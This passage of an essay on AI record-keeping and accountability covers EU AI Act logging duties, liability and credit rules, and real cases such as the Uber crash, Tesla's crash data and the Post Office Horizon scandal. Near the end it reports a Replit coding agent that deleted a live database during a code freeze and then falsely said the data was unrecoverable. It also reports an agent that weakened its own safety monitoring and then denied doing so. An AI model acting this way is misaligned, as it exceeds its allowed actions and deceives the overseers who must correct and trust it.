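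A standard is supposed to supply the missing detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also known as prEN 18229-1. It has sections on choosing which events to log, reviewing that choice over time, and storing and protecting the logs. It groups events by the purposes in Article 12, with headings for hazardous situations, substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider and monitoring by the deployer. As in the Act, remote biometric identification is the only use of AI with its own section. Because the standard is organised this way, logs that follow it may well be good evidence that a system is failing but poor evidence of a single bad decision.

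Several steps remain before the draft can have legal effect. The Serbian standards institute's entry for it, *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (ISS, 2026), lists a consultation from 28 May to 27 July 2026. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the draft builds on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft in June but was also unfinished. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité later listed the draft as still under development, although the standard on quality management had been published. Once the draft is published as a standard, the Commission has to review it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will submit a standard's reference for publication only if it finds that the standard reflects the law. Firms that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the Act.

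Even in December 2027, many systems may be exempt from the duty. A bank that puts its lending system into service in November 2027 and doesn't change its design doesn't have to add logging. Banks often replace language models, and a new model might count as a significant change, though a small edit to an agent's instructions probably wouldn't. The exemption therefore gives a cautious bank a reason to keep an old model in a system that nobody can properly investigate.

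### Six months and ten years

Once the duty applies, deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. Providers have the same minimum under *Art. 19 AI Act*, as the consultancy DATUREX reproduces it. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

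The technical documentation describes how the system is meant to work. An investigator in the ninth year could learn from it that the checking agent was meant to check dates, but might have no way to find out whether it checked this applicant's file. An applicant who learns of the deleted default eight months after the refusal could face the same problem.

Banks are a partial exception, because they must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer. Six months is also only a minimum, and a regulator could reasonably decide that it is too short for loans. But the words "under their control" leave another gap. If the summariser firm runs its model on its own servers, the log of step 3 may be under the firm's control and not the bank's. The bank then has to secure access by contract, which it can do in the written agreement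 that Article 25 requires. The July 2026 amendments made breaches of that requirement punishable by fines, but the requirement itself has been postponed.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer with nine seconds for each file has little support, so this duty would be a stronger basis for criticising the bank than for criticising the officer. This duty also starts in December 2027.

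### Investigating serious incidents

The Act's one explicit duty to look for causes is in Article 73. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and then investigate it without delay. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Aviation has a similar practice of leaving wreckage undisturbed until investigators have examined it.

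Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. One refusal based on an old file may not qualify, but refusing hundreds of women because of their sex almost certainly would.

Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, so it has applied since August 2026, although, as with Article 86, it is unclear whether it covers existing systems. A provider may therefore have to investigate an incident in a system that the Act did not require it to equip with logs. Equality bodies can ask the market surveillance authority under the amended Article 77 for documents created or maintained under the Act, but there may be few such documents until the record-keeping duties begin.

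### When a missing record counts against its keeper

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, deals with poor evidence differently, by changing who has to prove what. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The 1985 rules still apply to products sold earlier. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

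The loan applicant can't use the directive, because it compensates for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss or for discrimination on its own. Consider instead Paul, the warehouse worker in the staged accident whose powered exoskeleton lost power as he lifted a box. Suppose the exoskeleton was new and the accident real. If Paul presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, in an understandable form if necessary. The court must then presume that the exoskeleton was defective in any of these situations:

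- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The exoskeleton breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- It obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

A further presumption applies if the product is so complex that Paul still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its effect. The court must then presume whichever of these he shows to be likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption, and a good log would often be its best evidence.

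The duty to disclose covers evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a manufacturer that never made a log has nothing to withhold. The directive's preamble partly closes this gap by treating a product that lacks legally required logging as in breach of safety requirements. But until the AI Act's logging duty applies, an AI product without logs often won't be breaking any such law. Postponing that duty therefore also weakens the liability rules, and claimants will have to rely more on the presumption for complex products.

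None of these presumptions requires anyone to find the step that failed. The directive is the clearest example in EU law of holding organisations responsible for a whole system. It makes the manufacturer of a product and the manufacturer of its defective component jointly liable to the injured person. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, with similar rules on evidence for claims based on fault. That directive could have helped people with financial losses, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

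The loan applicant has a claim under the GDPR. Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and Article 5 requires the organisation in charge of the data to be able to show that it complied. If the bank can't show how old its copy of the credit file was, that gap in its records counts against it. Under Article 82 the bank must compensate the applicant for damage that the breach caused, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. Where several firms share responsibility for the same damage, each is liable for all of it and can then recover the others' shares. Somebody would need to decide between step 2 and step 3 only when the firms are settling those shares.

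Discrimination law has worked in a similar way for decades. In *Danfoss* (109/88, 1989), a Danish employer's pay system was so opaque that no employee could tell why they earned what they did. The Court of Justice held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), a rejected job applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but a court could treat the employer's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. An applicant who suspects that the bank scores women more harshly could make a similar argument. They would still need some initial evidence, and *Danfoss* required figures for a group, which a single refused applicant rarely has.

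### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "Your score was above our limit" isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

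In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in a circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It added in a 2023 circular that lenders can't choose the closest reason on the regulator's sample form if it isn't the real one. The CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, so its circulars may not be permanent, but the duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on them because it is in the statute and the regulation.

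The 2022 circular comes closer to Rudin's position than anything in the EU rules. It doesn't ban black-box models, but it makes lenders bear the risk of not understanding them. A court might reject a bank's Shapley values as inaccurate, a risk that is much smaller if the bank uses a four-line points sheet.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. In the loan case, if the notice gave "default" as a reason, the applicant would find no default in the bureau's current file and could see that the bank had used old data.

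For consumer loans, Regulation B also requires the lender to keep the application, any recorded information used to evaluate it, and the notice.

| Rule | What firms must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs (from December 2027) | Automatically generated logs under the firm's control | 6 months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it |
| AI Act, documentation (from December 2027) | Descriptions of the system and how the provider manages its quality | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
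| Regulation B | The application, the information used to evaluate it, and the notice | 25 months after the notice |

The American rule is narrower than the AI Act's, since it covers only credit, but it is better suited to a disputed loan. It applies to each application and specifies the material a reviewer would want. The retrieved file and the summary are both arguably information used in the evaluation. The rule doesn't clearly cover the other information needed to replay the decision, such as the model version, the agent's instructions and the random choices.

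American courts are also fairly lenient about lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve them once it should expect a lawsuit. A court may tell a jury to presume that lost records were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. A bank that deleted its agents' logs on a routine schedule before anyone complained would normally not face that presumption, though it might still have breached Regulation B.

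### Australia's recommendation on agents

Australia's Parliamentary Joint Select Committee on AI tabled its final report on 24 November 2026. According to Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, Recommendation 22 is that legal frameworks must be able to hold people or companies accountable when agents carry out tasks for which those people or companies would otherwise be responsible. This recommendation to the government is not yet law, but it endorses the principle behind *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that a company is responsible for what its software does.

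Such a rule determines who is responsible without requiring anyone to record what happened. Neely infers that the company is left to make sure its records are good, because an agent's confident explanation of its actions is weak evidence in a dispute. He would keep proper records for agents that spend money, make commitments for the business or advise customers, but not for low-stakes agents, such as those that draft summaries or book meetings.

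The loan run shows why it is hard to decide by task which agents need records. The agent at step 3 only drafts a summary, a task Neely would leave to a chat log, but that summary helped to cause the refusal. If the bank kept records only for the agents that check files and send letters, it would still be accountable for the whole decision but would lack the evidence it needed against its supplier.

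## How records have fared in real disputes and accidents

The loan run is an invented example, so its records contain everything needed to make the argument. Investigators of real events have to work with what a machine happened to store and what its owner hands over. Four cases show the difficulties: the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car in 2018, a lawsuit over a 2019 Tesla crash, the British Post Office's prosecution of people who ran its branches, and incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and 2026.

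These cases are well known because people suffered serious harm or fought over the evidence for years. They can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often. They also leave out incidents where an engineer read a good log and fixed the fault the same day. The Post Office case doesn't involve AI, but courts relied on software records for well over a decade, so it is a good test of what happens when judges trust a log.

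### A detailed log of a fatal crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recordings to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

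| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Nowhere and along the next lane, alternately |
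| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept treating a woman crossing the road as something that had just appeared. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

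The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for a full second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. The driver got no warning when the delay began. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a crash it couldn't avoid. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

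The car's log shows no sensor or system failures during the trip, so it points to Uber's design decisions rather than a malfunction as the cause of the crash. Investigators could hardly have established this from the wreckage.

Investigators could also ask what would have happened under a different design. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulations assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, but the margin is wide enough to suggest that switching the system off mattered.

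All of this relied on Uber's cooperation. Fortune (2018) reported about two weeks after the crash that the NTSB was depending on the company for data on how its car had been operating. Investigators checked Uber's data against the Volvo's own recording units, which covered 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, and found that the two agreed on the car's movements. The Volvo units did not record how Uber's software classified objects, so the classifications came from Uber alone. One reason to believe them is that they reflect badly on the company.

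The records also contradicted the driver's account. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the software's status. Data from the tablet showed that she had not touched it in the last 19 minutes. A camera had filmed her putting a phone in the bottom of the centre console before the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards that spot. Records from the streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

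The dashboard camera video could have misled investigators in the driver's favour. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, which would leave even an attentive driver little time. NTSB staff visited the road at the same hour and found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. Anyone using video to assess what a person could have noticed has to allow for the difference between what a camera records and what the eye sees.

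### Many causes and one prosecution

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks
- its ineffective oversight of drivers
- its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works
- Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs
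- insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department

It attributed the first three to Uber's poor safety culture.

Only the driver faced criminal charges. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no jury decided how much responsibility the company bore.

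The outcome resembles a moral crumple zone, but the driver had less excuse than the credit officer. Nothing on the officer's screen showed that the file was old. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It seems right to hold her partly responsible, but it is harder to see why nobody else answered in court for a car that its makers had designed to wait a second before braking.

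Better evidence might not have changed this, because the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. These limits help investigators get honest answers, as they do in aviation, but they also meant that the most thorough account of Uber's part in the death came from an agency that couldn't hold Uber responsible.

### Data that Tesla said it didn't have

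On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

After a crash, a Tesla packages its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. In May 2023, the claimants in a case over a fatal crash began asking Tesla for this data. Tesla searched its servers using the two identifiers under which it normally files snapshots, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In 2024 the claimants got the car's computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key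 data in a fatal crash* reports that a hacker working for the claimants examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and, within minutes, found the snapshot data, marked for deletion, and a message confirming that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

That confirmation was valuable because it was stored outside Tesla's servers. Without it, the claimants would have had to rely on the company's statement that nothing had arrived. It worked much like a digest printed on a refusal letter, although nobody had planned for it to do so.

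In her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had the data on its servers all along and was negligent in failing to find it, but she did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld it deliberately. The claimants had asked her to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused both requests, partly because the claimants now had the data and three months to prepare. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs of recovering and analysing the data.

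Some of what happened to the data is still unclear. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a member of the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the data had been there all along. They also describe a police visit to a Tesla service centre two months after the crash. The technician there said he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching it on could have started automatic processes that overwrote the snapshot.

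The claimants might easily have gone to trial without this evidence. It was available because the police had kept the computers and the claimants found someone with the rare skill to read them. The hacker said that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he couldn't extract it after a similar accident today. Tighter security may protect records from tampering, but if only the manufacturer can read them, injured people depend more on the company they are suing.

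*Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports a separate Florida case in which a state judge penalised Tesla for repeatedly failing to hand over documents about vehicle testing. Tesla eventually supplied them in a format that made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs". People with a right to see records also need them in a form they can search and read.

### What the Tesla data settled

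With the snapshot, the claimants could reconstruct what the car had detected. In the video they showed the jury, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At a constant 62 mph (91 feet per second), it would have been 1.9 and 1.3 seconds from impact at those distances.

According to Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had also detected a stop sign and the end of the road. It gave no audible warning of any of these obstacles and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut down with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash, but the car gave no reason for the shutdown. An investigator can therefore place the shutdown precisely in the sequence of events without knowing why it happened.

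Both sides relied on the same data. Tesla's lawyer said it proved that McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road. The claimants' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. These claims are compatible. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at that speed, but this doesn't explain why the car gave no warning of obstacles it had detected.

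McGee had overridden the car's 45 mph limit. Even after the data turned up, the parties disagreed about which functions had remained active, including whether he had disabled the automatic brakes by pressing the accelerator. A log of inputs and outputs can leave such a question open if it doesn't record whether each safeguard was on. In the loan run, the equivalent would be a log showing that the checking agent had passed the file but not whether its date check was on.

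The most damaging records for Tesla may have been those from before the crash. The car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months McGee owned it. He would often pull over, put the car into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Despite these records, Tesla had not significantly restricted his use of the system. Uber also had a camera pointed at a driver who looked down for a third of the journey. An organisation that has recorded such a pattern can hardly argue that the result was unforeseeable, so good records can increase its share of the blame.

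On 1 August 2025, the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jury held Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, leaving 67% for McGee, who had settled with the claimants separately. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the total combined roughly $43 million, Tesla's third of about $129 million in compensation, with $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

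We can't tell how much the recovered data affected those figures. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the judge should have excluded evidence about the data dispute. The jury may have been reacting to what the car did, to how Tesla had handled the data, or to both. The 33% was a judgement about fault rather than a figure derived from the log, and another jury with the same records might have chosen a different number.

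The verdict isn't final. Bloom upheld it in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, three states and a business coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed Tesla in the appeal. The Chamber (2026) lists the case as pending.

### The Post Office's accounts

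In the Tesla case, accurate records were hard to obtain, while the sub-postmasters who ran British post office branches faced courts that accepted inaccurate records.

From 1999, Post Office branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a system built and operated by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. When Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt, or as evidence of theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them by the Post Office itself. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

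A fault found in 2015, known as the Dalmellington bug, shows how honest work could produce a shortfall. A sub-postmaster recorded sending £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen appeared to freeze, and each further press of the key recorded the transfer again. Horizon recorded four transfers, totalling £32,000, although only £8,000 had moved, so the accounts were wrong by £24,000. The log listed every entry in order under the right user, and each matched a real key press. An investigator who checked only whether the log was complete and unaltered would have found nothing wrong.

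In *Bates v Post Office*, decided in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch transaction data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the original version of Horizon, they could insert transactions that appeared to come from the branch. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely.

Many prosecutions relied on the inference that a sub-postmaster had made the entries under their name, and remote access undermined it. The existence of remote access doesn't show that Fujitsu staff caused most of the shortfalls, and Fraser's findings about bugs would have cast doubt on the accounts even without it. But a name in the "actor" field is good evidence of who acted only if nobody else can write under that name. Tamper-evident storage doesn't ensure this, since it would have preserved an entry made through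 the support staff's normal access as faithfully as any other.

Fujitsu held more detailed audit data that could have helped distinguish faults from thefts. The Post Office could request this data but often prosecuted without it. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, holding that the Post Office had neither properly investigated Horizon's reliability nor disclosed what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024, without a court re-examining each one. When a public inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025, nobody from the Post Office or Fujitsu had been criminally charged over the scandal.

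### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section because it was burdensome and did little to catch the errors that mattered. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and the change took effect in 2000, just as branches were starting to use Horizon.

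A sub-postmaster could rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the lists of known faults, and a defendant who didn't know that a fault existed could hardly ask for the right document. The difficulty also arose in civil cases. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, argued in one that Horizon had caused his shortfall. He represented himself and lost in 2007, and the judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000.

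Reform has been slow. In 2021, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed a two-stage test. The party relying on the software would first disclose known errors, how it manages changes to the software and who has access. If this gave reason to doubt the record, that party would have to prove it was reliable. The Ministry of Justice took evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. The ministry suggested that routine digital material, such as text messages and photographs, should fall outside any stricter rule. The presumption was still in force when the call for evidence closed.

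The two-stage test would suit disputes over AI decisions well. Before using its log to discipline the credit officer, the bank would have to disclose known faults in the summariser and say who could edit the records. The officer would then have a realistic chance of challenging the log. I would also treat the bank's records as strong evidence against the bank, which had every opportunity to correct them, but as weaker evidence against an officer or applicant who has never had access to the system.

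### Agents' accounts of their own actions

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Replit's platform kept the history of the agent's commands, and Lemkin published screenshots of the agent's messages.

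When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent gave an account with three parts:

| What the agent wrote | How it compares with other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the database without permission | Matches the command history and the missing data |
| It had "panicked" when it saw empty results | Nothing in a history of commands could confirm this |
| The deletion could not be undone | False, because Lemkin restored the data |

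The agent's confession was accurate, but that didn't make the rest of its account reliable. If Lemkin had believed its mistaken claim that the data couldn't be recovered and given up, the claim could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. A language model can produce the word "panic" because people often use it to explain such mistakes. Replit's engineers didn't need to settle why the agent acted as it did to find a remedy. It had been able to delete live data during a freeze, so the company said it would separate development databases from live ones. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and apologised, so the company accepted responsibility without a court's involvement or an agreed explanation of the agent's behaviour.

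An agent's account can also be false about what it did. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's published incidents included one in which an agent weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. OpenAI needed some other source to know that the denial was false, which is a good reason to keep logs where the agent can't change them.

People are no more reliable as sole witnesses. The safety driver in Tempe and the technician at the Tesla service centre both gave accounts that machine records contradicted. In each case, it makes sense to check the account against a record its author couldn't have written. In the Replit case, an outsider would still have to trust Replit for the full command history, much as the NTSB had to trust Uber.

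### Compliance without reconstruction

An organisation can follow every record-keeping rule and still be unable to explain a decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, writes that investigators repeatedly discover this after automated systems fail. The paper reports no cases of its own, so it is better evidence of how this might happen than of how often it does. Solozobov distinguishes evidence that somebody followed a procedure from evidence that lets an investigator reconstruct a decision and judge whether the process was adequate. At the bank, a tick beside "human review completed" would be the first kind of evidence, and the summary the officer saw would be the second.

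Solozobov rates four types of system by how much of the second kind they produce automatically. The ratings cover six things an investigator needs: the decision's context, logic, thresholds and timing, signs of its quality, and any human override.

| Type of system | Items produced automatically | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Machine learning combined with rules | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
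| Machine learning with human review | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Teams of agents that delegate tasks | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |

Investigators may still be able to examine a team of agents that scores zero, because an item counts only if the system produces it without extra logging. With extra logging, two of the agents' six items would be partly available. Giving half marks for partial items raises the agents' score to 0.17 and doesn't change the ranking. Solozobov expects that linked records of each delegated task would make four items partly available, but only if every agent's supplier cooperates. The other two, the logic and the thresholds, would remain unavailable because they depend on what happens inside the models. One person assigned these ratings by analysis, without testing any real systems.

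Horizon was conventional accounting software that followed fixed rules, so it would presumably score near the top of the scale, yet courts used its records to convict hundreds of innocent people. Solozobov cautions that the score measures only a system's starting point and that organisations can still fail. The Post Office failed by treating a record of what the software had done as proof of what had happened in the branch.

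The same gap exists in the loan run. Solozobov observes that a record accurately shows what the system received, not what it should have received. A perfect record of step 2 would contain the outdated credit file but would not show that the credit bureau had since deleted the default. Someone would have to compare the file with the bureau's current version to find that out.

Usually nobody makes that comparison until somebody complains, and some errors never lead to a complaint. In Solozobov's example, a fraudulent payment would score 0.85 for risk with current data but scores 0.62 with old data, which is below the threshold for review. No reviewer sees the payment, and its record looks the same as that of an honest one. Similarly, the bank could approve a loan it should have refused because an old file omits a recent default. The borrower would have no reason to object, and the bank might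 learn of the mistake only if the borrower stopped paying. To find such errors sooner, the bank would have to check a random sample of approved loans against the bureau's current files.
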